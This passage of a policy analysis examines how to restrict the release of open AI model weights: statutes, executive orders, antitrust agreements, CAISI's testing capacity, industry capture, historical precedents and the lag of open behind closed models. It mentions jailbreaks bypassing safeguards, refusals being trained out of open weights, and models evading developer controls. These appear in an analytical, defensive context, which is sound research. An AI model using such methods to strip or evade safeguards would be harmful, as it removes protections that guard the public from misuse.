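A business review letter from the Justice Department needs no new law. The television case is an ordinary example. INTV (1993) wrote to the department on November 18, 1993, shortly before its exemption expired, and asked to continue its program. The department announced on January 25, 1994, that it would not object. (The press release misprints the year as 1993.) The answer took 68 days and came eight weeks after the exemption had lapsed. The case was also fairly easy. The department noted in its letter that the association had no direct control over its members' programs and each station made its own choices, whereas an agreement to withhold weights would exist to bind its members.

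The department can work much faster in an emergency. On March 24, 2020, it promised to answer requests about COVID-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information, and it issued its first such letter on April 4, to a group of medical suppliers. Singh, writing in ProMarket, cites these letters as proof that the process can be quick enough for AI security. However, the suppliers wanted to get more masks and medicine to hospitals, and officials would probably need longer to approve a plan to reduce supply.

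| Route | Time to set it up | Time to apply it to one model |
|---|---|---|
| **Statute** | FRONTIER Act: draft in June 2026, bill on July 23, not law by early December. SAFE AI Act: up to 18 months more after passage | An emergency order could take effect the same day |
| **Executive action** | Voluntary framework: two months from the June 2 order. Export controls: already available | Fable 5: order three days after release, lifted after 18. GPT-5.6: 13 days from limited to public launch |
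| **Exemption, then agreement** | Television: 16 months from House vote to law, then 24 to the networks' standards. Schiff–Banks bill: introduced July 23, 2026, not law by early December | Same day, if the contract has a trigger and an auditor has tested the model |
| **Business review letter** | 68 days in 1993–94; seven days promised for COVID-19, plus time to negotiate the agreement | As above, but a new restriction may need a new letter |

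Executive action was the fastest route to set up in 2026, since both statutory routes still had to pass the same Congress. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia was still pushing in late August for a September committee session on the act. If both bills passed on the same day, the antitrust exemption would take effect first, but developers would still have to negotiate the agreement.

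Once a mandate and an agreement both exist, neither is much faster than the other. Whether either one stops a release in time depends on when somebody with the power to stop it learns of the danger. Suppose a developer's staff discover a dangerous ability on day 0, and the company plans to publish on day 20. An auditor who finds out on day 2 can trigger the agreement that day. A Commerce Secretary who finds out on day 25 is too late, even if the order takes only an hour to write. A law requiring developers to report dangerous results immediately would remove most of this difference.

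Companies move fastest when they act alone. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model but held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, then published them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai needed neither a law nor a rival's consent. The episode shows that a developer can quickly arrange a short delay, but not that rivals could quickly agree on a long one.

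### What developers and CAISI each know

A developer knows what it trained a model on, can study versions nobody else has seen, and can watch how customers use the finished product. It can also reassign staff faster than most government offices could. In the month before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by transferring staff from other teams.

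Even so, Amazon's researchers found the bypass after Anthropic, two governments and several private groups had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards. Developers can evidently learn from one another, which supports letting them share information. But they have a commercial interest in the test results. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or assign to vendors they choose.

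CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump changed the government's term for AI to "super intelligence" (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that its technical staff is widely regarded as among the best in Washington. The staff includes Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning OpenAI's models.

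The center is short of money rather than talent. It has about $15 million this year. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000, so the whole budget would pay for roughly 43, with nothing left for computing. IFP estimates that a minimal version would need $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the center needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June a House committee approved his bill to write the center into law. The bill would raise the center's funding to only $20 million, because a House rule caps the amount.

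Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Transformer found that the published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The comparison is crude because CAISI may report its findings privately, but it suggests that a government can build a strong testing body if it pays for one. Neither institute can legally regulate developers.

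CAISI needs the companies' consent to access their models. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind before release, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its role as leading unclassified evaluations. Other agencies hold most of the government's classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers. Those subjects are the one area where officials clearly know more than developers, who may be unable to tell whether a model's advice on a weapon would work.

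Officials also may not listen to the experts they have. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that its findings had little influence on the export controls. The decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members. Anthropic later said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

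Outsiders can't easily judge the quality of CAISI's work on American models. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter about reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. The center has published assessments of Chinese models since then, so ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) is too broad in saying that it had stopped publishing research by November. The article also reports that the center had no permanent leader.

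### Testing a model that others will change

One of those assessments shows why open weights are harder to test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated July 8, 22 days after Z.ai published the model's weights. CAISI found that the model was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. CAISI also tested whether prompts could get past the model's safeguards, but according to NIST (2026), people who run the model themselves can circumvent the safeguards however well those safeguards resist prompts.

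The industry's new work on safeguards has the same limitation. Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating jailbreaks, the techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. It would score how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily people could find it. For published weights, the model's capability without refusals matters far more than how easily people could find a jailbreak, because anyone can look up how to train refusals away.

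Evaluators can try to measure the danger of releasing a model's weights by attacking the model as a criminal would. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. That version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its high-risk threshold. This kind of test is much better evidence for deciding whether to release weights than a test of the model's refusals.

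Testing gives only a lower limit on what outsiders might achieve. If testers try to make a model dangerous and fail, the model may lack the ability, or they may have used the wrong method. IFP notes that finding a model's best performance takes experimentation with the software around it. Outsiders can keep experimenting for years, using training data and tools that did not exist when the testers finished.

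Suppose each serious attempt to unlock a dangerous ability has an independent 2% chance of success. A testing team that makes 10 attempts has an 18% chance of unlocking it at least once, while outsiders who make 100 attempts after publication have an 87% chance. Real attempts are not independent, because people copy one another's methods, but the testers remain at a disadvantage even if they are more skilled than any single attacker.

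Neither developers nor the government has solved this problem. CAISI is still writing guidance on how to measure "uplift," the extra ability a person gains from using a model, and NIST is taking public comments on the draft until February 22, 2027.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

Nobody has directly compared how well developers and officials predict misuse. A fair trial would give both the same weights, computing power and time before a model's release. Each team would modify the model and record a sealed prediction of how well the strongest altered version would perform six months later. Independent testers would then collect the altered versions in circulation and measure them. They would have to count missed dangerous abilities and false alarms separately, because a team that called every model dangerous would never miss a dangerous ability.

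If CAISI did as well as the developers under these conditions, more money and guaranteed access would largely answer the objection that officials lack expertise. If the developers did much better, the government would have good reason to rely on their tests, although it could still set the threshold itself. The trial would be safe only with models that everyone already considered fit to publish, so testers who made good predictions in it might not do as well with more dangerous models.

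Speed is easier to measure than technical expertise. For each model, a developer could record when its staff first noticed a dangerous ability, when they told someone with the authority to stop the release, and when a restriction took effect. Comparable records from several companies and agencies would show whether delays came from slow officials, from developers who reported late, or from lawyers who would not let rivals talk to each other. An antitrust exemption would help only with the delays caused by lawyers.

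## Who decides, and in whose interest

Better tests and faster decisions would not settle who should choose the capability threshold, or how a bad choice could be corrected. Accountability means that outsiders can see a decision to withhold weights, contest it and get it reversed. Capture means that companies have shaped a rule or agreement meant to restrain them so that it serves them instead. Accountability does not rule out capture, because a rule can go through every public procedure and still favor the companies that wrote the first draft. Officials who decide in secret are not accountable, but they may still decide fairly.

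### What outsiders could see and challenge

Suppose a small company builds medical software on a developer's open weights, and the developer never publishes the next version. If a federal rule is the reason, the company can read the rule. Agencies ordinarily have to publish a proposed rule, accept comments and explain the final version. People harmed by the rule can usually ask a court to review it. These general requirements would normally apply to the minimum standards that the Under Secretary of Commerce would write under the FRONTIER Act.

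An emergency order under the same bill would give the software company much less say. Only the developer would get a hearing, and nobody could comment before the order is issued. If the developer doesn't appeal, perhaps because it is content to sell access instead, the model's users would have to persuade a court that they can sue on their own.

Under the Schiff–Banks bill, the software company might never learn that an agreement exists. As introduced in the U.S. Senate, the bill bars officials from publicly releasing the signatories' notice or any information derived from it that would reveal its substance. The Justice Department may use the notice only in connection with a possible injunction. Read strictly, this limit would stop the department from passing a warning about a dangerous model to another agency that could act on it. The signatories could announce their agreement themselves,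 but the bill doesn't require them to do so or to give public reasons.

If the software company did find out, it could bring an antitrust suit. It would have to show a loss to its business or property to win damages, but only a threatened loss to get an injunction. The Clayton Act, as quoted in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, lets "any person, firm, corporation, or association" seek an injunction. A volunteer who had lost only a free research tool might struggle to get either remedy. The plaintiff would probably see the notice during the lawsuit, because the signatories would have to prove that they had sent it.

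Supporters of the bill can defend this secrecy, because the notice has to describe a specific danger. A public notice that a certain model can break into a certain kind of power-plant controller would tell attackers where to look. But this justifies hiding only the technical details, not the names of the signatories, the kind of model they are withholding or the date when they will reconsider.

### The testing framework that the White House kept private

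Government decisions can be secret too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the White House had not published its voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, more than a month after finishing it. The June executive order did not require publication, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

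Some companies knew far more about the framework than others. Axios reported that industry participants had sent back edits to a draft, but officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the final version when they presented it in early August, so even these participants were working largely from memory. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies officials never briefed would have to decide whether to join a process whose rules they had not read. Critics cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) warned that the government might be quietly choosing who gets a head start.

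Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework, the names of the participants and the criteria for choosing "trusted partners," who get early access to models, but not for the classified tests. The group alleges that independent and open-source developers seem to have no way to become trusted partners. It also argues that secrecy defeats the usual remedies, since "courts cannot review action they cannot identify."

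The administration reached an agreement with the group in September but declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Earlier, in May, a page about the Commerce Department's agreements to test models from Microsoft, Google and xAI disappeared from the department's website, and officials did not immediately explain why, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

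| | FRONTIER Act (July) | Schiff–Banks bill | White House framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public notice** | Developers publish reports on new models | None | Officials announced it but withheld the text |
| **Comment** | Normally required for rules, but not for emergency orders | None | Selected companies edited a draft |
| **Reasons** | The Secretary must make a finding before each order | In a confidential notice | None published |
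| **Court review** | Available for final orders | Available through antitrust suits | No clear route |
| **Open-source developers** | Can request a hearing if an order targets them | Can sue if they learn of the agreement and can show harm | Exempt in August |

The secrecy in the Schiff–Banks bill would be harder to undo than the White House's secrecy about its framework. A president can publish the framework at any time, and a nonprofit can argue in court that existing law requires publication. If Congress passed the bill, a statute would forbid officials to release the notices.

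On the other hand, companies can't force others to sign an agreement. Protect Democracy says the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the June directive that took its two models offline. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute on export controls, exempts those controls from public comment and from most ordinary court review. So an official can currently stop a release with less explanation than a court would demand from a group of companies defending an antitrust suit.

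### Who gains from a low threshold

A company that sells access to its models gains when free rivals disappear, so it has a reason to want restrictions on publishing weights to start at a low capability threshold, which would keep more models private. It has this reason whether Congress or the companies set the threshold. It might even prefer a law, which would bind competitors who would never sign an agreement.

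In the earlier example of 100 models, only one was dangerous, but a crude test flagged 40, and withholding all 40 did society more harm than good. Suppose a closed developer earns an extra $100 million for each model withheld from free release. It would earn an extra $4 billion under the crude test, but only $100 million under a perfect test that flagged just the dangerous model. The developer would profit more from the test that society ought to reject, and it could sincerely describe that test as the cautious choice.

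Developers that publish their weights have the opposite incentive, and so do companies that sell them chips. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the August framework exempted open models. Nvidia staff had attended the meetings on the framework. A week earlier, the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who advocates open models, had met President Trump and the Commerce Secretary.

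That sequence looks like lobbying, but it doesn't prove that Nvidia won the exemption. Officials may have thought private early access made little sense for models that anyone could soon download. They also told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Because the White House published neither the exemption nor its reasons, outsiders had no good way to tell whether the exemption was a technical judgment or a favor.

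Politicians can also bend a public rule. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's testing center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Closer contact could help the president get good technical advice, but it could also let his staff press the center to find a favored company's model safe or a critic's model dangerous. Protect Democracy argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies that would not let it use their technology in certain ways.

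### The carmakers' joint work on pollution

The federal government encouraged American carmakers to work together on cleaner exhausts. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used that cooperation to delay the technology since 1953.

Time's *Autos* described the main example, a connector that fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine and cost buyers $5 to $10. The companies put it on all cars from the 1963 models onward, but the department said they could have done so a year earlier and had agreed to wait. It also accused executives of lying when they called it "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models. The carmakers did install the controls that year, but the department said they did so only because companies outside the industry had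 developed similar devices.

The carmakers denied all of this, and no court decided whether it was true. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without returning an indictment. After eight months of negotiation, the two sides settled through a consent decree, a court order whose terms both accept, but the carmakers refused to admit liability.

Outsiders could object to the settlement but could not stop it. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1969) records that the parties made the decree public on September 11 and that the judge held an open hearing on October 28. States, counties, cities and pollution-control districts came to speak. Several, including New York and Los Angeles County, also asked to join the case. The judge refused because nearly all of them were seeking treble damages and wanted to force a trial that would help them get the money. He did arrange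 for claimants to subpoena the grand jury's evidence if they could show good cause.

By 1981, outsiders had more power over the case. That August, the Justice Department and the carmakers agreed not to renew parts of the decree that barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the department had skipped the procedure Congress created for such changes in 1974, which required it to explain the change, discuss alternatives and invite public comments. The judge's order, *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (Curtis, 1981), set the agreement aside and let the group intervene. A year later the court entered the *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), again without a trial.

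The case supports the fear that companies can use a joint safety project to protect themselves, even when the government has endorsed it, but the evidence consists of accusations. The carmakers also had a different incentive. They saved money by delaying a safety device, whereas developers who withheld dangerous weights would be delaying a product that might cause harm, which at least favors safety. Outside competition could also be riskier with AI. When an outside inventor built a pollution device, it showed that the carmakers could move faster, and the air got cleaner. An outside developer who published weights might show that the signatories had exaggerated a danger, but if the danger was real, publication could spread it.

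### The industry codes of 1933

During the Great Depression, Congress let trade associations draft "codes of fair competition" for their industries under the National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933. Once President Roosevelt approved a code, it bound every firm in the industry, and antitrust law no longer applied to what the code allowed. Industries adopted more than 500 codes.

The codes formally had most of the protections that the Schiff–Banks bill lacks. The act prohibited codes that promoted monopoly or oppressed small businesses. The National Recovery Administration, which ran the program, held public hearings and published the codes, and separate boards advised it on behalf of workers and consumers. But trade associations usually wrote the drafts, and industry members held most of the seats on the bodies that enforced the codes. In 1934, a review board led by the lawyer Clarence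 Darrow concluded that large companies had used many codes against small ones. Hugh Johnson, who ran the administration, rejected the board's work as superficial and inaccurate.

Economists still disagree about how the codes affected the recovery. Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian (2004), in *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression*, modeled an economy in which firms could collude if they paid high wages. They estimated that such policies explain about 60% of the weakness of the recovery. Gauti Eggertsson (2012), in *Was the New Deal Contractionary?*, concluded that the codes helped the recovery. In his model, interest rates are already at zero and people expect prices to fall, so a policy that makes them expect rising prices encourages them to spend.

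Neither estimate is much help in judging a limit on the release of a few AI models, because the codes covered most of American industry and raised both prices and wages. The codes are more useful as evidence about procedure. If Darrow's board was right, large firms dominated many of them despite hearings, advisory boards and government approval.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the system in *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935). The Court objected that Congress had given the president almost unlimited discretion over the codes, and that Congress could not give trade associations the power to make law. A modern statute that enforced whatever threshold AI companies agreed on would invite the same objections. It would be less vulnerable if Congress defined the danger itself and made an agency responsible for the threshold.

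### Anthropic's draft bill

In a recent example of a company trying to shape a mandate, Anthropic had been showing congressional offices a confidential draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

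The draft relies on independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. As Hashim explains, the evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome audits." Banning payment that depends on results would not prevent this, because a company could still hire a more lenient evaluator the following year.

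To stop a release, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluator. The court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and the department could never set its own standards for evaluators or for safe models. Hashim did praise the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

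The draft protects the developer very well but offers almost nothing to a member of the public who fears the model. The developer would not have to withdraw anything until it had received a detailed case against it and a judge had made a decision.

In the draft, Anthropic proposed a high bar for blocking models. This does not fit the usual theory that big AI companies want strict rules to keep out rivals, a suspicion Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson had voiced a month earlier. Anthropic probably wanted a high bar because a general power to block models would apply to its own products, and the government had just used such a power against it. A limit that covered only published weights would hardly affect the company. A closed developer may therefore want a high threshold for blocking models in general and a low one for blocking the release of weights, but the leaked draft is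 evidence only of the first preference.

Anthropic's spokesperson called the draft a set of "sensible policies" that the company had promoted openly since June. After several days of criticism, the company promised changes, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a longer defense by Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, with Mowshowitz's replies.

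Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see what Anthropic's policy framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything the company hoped to see in law. He said the company would revise the section on state law to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. The thresholds came from existing California law, though he agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. He argued that the power to block a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the requirements for using it can't be so strict that nobody does.

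Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, took the risk of abuse seriously. But unlike Anthropic, he thought that when a mistake can't be undone, the government should be able to take a model down first and let the company challenge the decision quickly afterward. He pointed out that officials had already done this to Fable 5 without a proper procedure, and argued that a formal one would be better for everybody.

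His argument is even stronger for weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released. Cimino's worry about abuse remains, but a short time limit on the initial order would address much of it. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order is one such compromise.

### Matching safeguards to dangers

Outside evaluators reduce the risk that a company will misreport its own tests or exaggerate the danger of a rival's model, but they help much less if the company chooses them. A regulator could license evaluators, assign them at random, and pay them from a common fund that every developer contributes to. Evaluators would then not risk losing a client by reporting a problem. But evaluators only apply a threshold, so they can't correct one that the industry has set too low.

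To reduce secrecy, every restriction, whether a government order or a private agreement, could come with a short public statement that names the model, the type of danger, the test and the date of the next review. Officials could keep the technical details confidential. Open-source developers would know what to challenge, and researchers could check whether restrictions repeatedly applied to free competitors. The statements would make a pattern of biased decisions easier to prove, though they would not prevent such decisions.

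Section 708 of the Defense Production Act shows that Congress can combine an antitrust exemption with more openness. Officials ordinarily publish notice of the meetings where companies develop an agreement, and interested people can submit their views. Congress could add these steps to the Schiff–Banks bill for setting the threshold, and still allow an immediate restriction when a particular model fails it.

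Giving open developers seats on the board helps prevent a one-sided threshold, provided that those seats carry real power. On a nine-member board with five closed developers, two open developers and two independent scientists, a simple-majority rule would let the closed developers lower the threshold by themselves. If a change needed seven votes, they would have to persuade at least two other members. The seven-vote rule would be dangerous in an emergency, though, because three members could block action. The board could let an independent evaluator impose a 30-day hold immediately and require seven votes only to extend it. The independent seats matter too, because open developers have their own commercial interest in a high threshold.

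Government supervision can address dangers that a balanced board would miss. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposes that companies and civil society write safety standards together while a public agency oversees them and penalizes violations. The precedents it draws on include the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission, and an industry-led body that writes rules to prevent blackouts and is overseen by a federal energy regulator. But Brookings says such cooperation should not affect prices or output. An agreement to withhold weights limits output by design, so it would need closer supervision than the article describes. Supervision also does little good if the supervisor answers to a president who plays favorites, so developers and users still need access to a court.

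Expiry dates help when a restriction outlives the danger that justified it. If a restriction ends after a year unless renewed, the people who want to keep it would have to justify it with new test results. Expiry does less against a threshold biased from the start, because the same companies can vote to renew it. Expiry can also remove a protection along with a restriction. The carmakers' decree restrained the companies, and in 1981 they and the Justice Department tried to end its restrictions without public comment. Congress could put an expiry date on each decision to withhold weights without putting one on the duties to publish reasons and submit to outside evaluation.

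## Who is bound: outsiders, open-source developers and foreign laboratories

Independent evaluators, published reasons and expiry dates affect only developers that a law or agreement covers. The companies most likely to sign an agreement already keep their best weights private, while those most likely to publish dangerous weights, many of them in China, have shown little interest in joint restraint.

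### Likely signatories and likely releasers

Within nine hours on September 12, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), OpenAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed slower AI development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). All four companies sell access to their strongest models instead of publishing them. Huamani (2026) collected other executives' reactions in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that each company should make its own technology safe and already had enough reason to do so. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said no new laws were needed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

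Meta matters most here because it is a large American company that publishes the weights of strong models, though not all of them. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced the company's most capable models on October 12, with access through an API. Three days later, Meta released the weights of a different model (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). An agreement with a high capability threshold might therefore restrict Meta little at first, since Meta would probably already be withholding the weights of any models above the threshold.

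| Developer | Country | Weights | Endorsed a slower pace on September 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | US | Private | Yes |
| **OpenAI** | US | Strongest models private, gpt-oss published | Yes |
| **Google DeepMind** | US and UK | Strongest models private, smaller Gemma models published | Yes |
| **SpaceXAI** | US | Strongest models private, some older ones published | Yes |
| **Meta** | US | Muse Wonder private, Muse Spark Open published | No, and later rejected the idea |
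| **Amazon** | US | Ergo published | No |
| **Moonshot AI** | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro published | No |
| **Z.ai** | China | GLM-5.3 published | No |
| **DeepSeek** | China | V4.1-Flash published | No |
| **Alibaba** | China | Qwen3.8 published | No |

The last column is only a rough guide to who would sign an agreement on weights, because the executives were discussing how fast to develop AI. A company could oppose a general slowdown and still agree not to publish a model that helps people make viruses. Two of the Chinese companies have also shown some caution. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3 for two weeks and warned publicly about the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and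 says it cut its hacking skills*.

The four companies that endorsed a slowdown soon faced a lawsuit accusing them of having already agreed on one. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) appeared nine days after the endorsements and described possible harm to paying subscribers. Matching public statements do not prove an agreement, but the suit gives other companies a reason not to join until Congress passes an antitrust exemption.

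Open-weight developers also have a commercial reason to stay out of an agreement. For example, five American companies might publish competing models, each with open-weight business worth $100 million a year. If one signed an agreement and withheld its next model, the other four might share its $100 million. If four signed, the fifth could collect their $400 million by publishing alone. Each new signature makes refusing more profitable for the rest, so the agreement gets harder to complete as more companies join. A mandate avoids this problem within the United States by covering all five at once.

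### How far open models trail closed ones

The time available to act depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. The most detailed study of hacking ability is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). It matched each open model with an earlier closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases.

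The first of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a security expert. Each model had five attempts at every task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from February, which puts it four months behind. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind.

The second kind of test simulated whole computer networks. In one, a model had to complete a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Together, the two kinds of test give the four-to-seven-month range mentioned earlier. The open models were also cheaper to run. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

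AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. The results also do not show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not carry out a long plan. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models, so the true gap may be a little shorter. The study covers only hacking, so it does not measure how far open models trail in biology.

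*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for the research group Epoch AI in October, gives a slightly longer estimate. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on an index of cybersecurity tests, above a closed model from March (157) and below two from April (162 and 165). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

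Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from their end dates. AISI measures the lag up to the open model's release, while Epoch measures it up to the date of its own comparison, when GLM-5.3 had already been public for almost two months. If the lag is measured to late August, when Z.ai published the weights, the same scores give four to six months, which agrees with AISI's estimate.

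In July, AISI could not say whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that closed models had made in April. By December it had an answer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses and found that they performed similarly. Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, almost five months after Mythos 5 came out in June. Moonshot said it had cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro. The cuts may have weakened the model, but it still performed about as well as Mythos 5, which Washington had taken offline in June.

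In general ability, the leading Chinese open-weight model trails closed models by less time than the leading American one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) scored models on an index that combines many tests, then counted the days since a public closed model first reached the same score. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model on this index, was almost three times as far behind at release as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

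| Source | Open model | Comparable closed model | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AISI, July, short hacking tasks** | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| **AISI, July, simulated networks** | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| **Mantell and Stewart, October, hacking index** | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | About 4 to 6 months |
| **AISI, December, simulated networks** | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | Almost 5 months |
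| **Raschka, December, general ability** | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| **Raschka, December, general ability** | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days |

These figures compare open models with the best closed model, and other closed models may be no better than the open ones. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that the Chinese model scored above Meta's Muse Wonder and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another general index. A company in that position would be promising to withhold capabilities that others could soon get by downloading a competitor's model.

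The lag also starts only when a closed model becomes public. Its developer may have had the same ability in private for months before then, so its own staff get more warning than the table suggests.

### How much delay each restriction buys

Suppose a closed laboratory reaches a dangerous capability in month 0. An American open-weight developer could publish a model with the same capability in month 3, and a foreign one could do so between months 4 and 7. All three dates are assumptions, although the foreign range is based on AISI's estimate for hacking.

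The public gets a capability as soon as any developer publishes it. A restriction therefore delays access from the date the first developer would have published it until the date the first developer not covered by the restriction publishes it.

| Restriction | First public release | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | Month 3 | None |
| **Agreement among closed laboratories only** | Month 3 | None |
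| **Agreement that includes the American open developer** | Months 4 to 7 | 1 to 4 months |
| **Mandate on all American developers** | Months 4 to 7 | 1 to 4 months |

The agreement among closed laboratories does not delay the first release, because its members were not going to publish their weights anyway. It would help only if one of them decided to publish. If a closed laboratory had planned to publish in month 1, for example, the agreement would delay the first release by two months.

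The last two rows look the same only because the example has one American open developer. If a second could publish in month 3½ and refused to sign, the agreement would delay release by half a month. The mandate would still delay it by one to four months, provided it was already in force and officials acted before month 3.

The delay would be shorter still with several foreign developers. If one foreign developer is equally likely to publish at any time between months 4 and 7, its average release date is month 5.5. With four such developers acting independently, the earliest release comes, on average, at 4 + 3/5, or month 4.6, so the average delay falls from 2.5 months to 1.6. The four Chinese companies in the earlier table can learn from one another's published models, so they are not really independent, and this could bring the first release forward.

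The assumption that an American developer would release first may also be wrong. By Raschka's figures, the leading Chinese developer published after about two months and the leading American one after almost six. If a dangerous capability followed the same schedule, the foreign release would come first, and none of the restrictions in the table would delay it.

Amodei accepts a similar limit for slowing development. In the essay that Berkowitz describes, he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. Withholding weights, by contrast, does not by itself use up the American lead, because a closed laboratory can keep improving its models.

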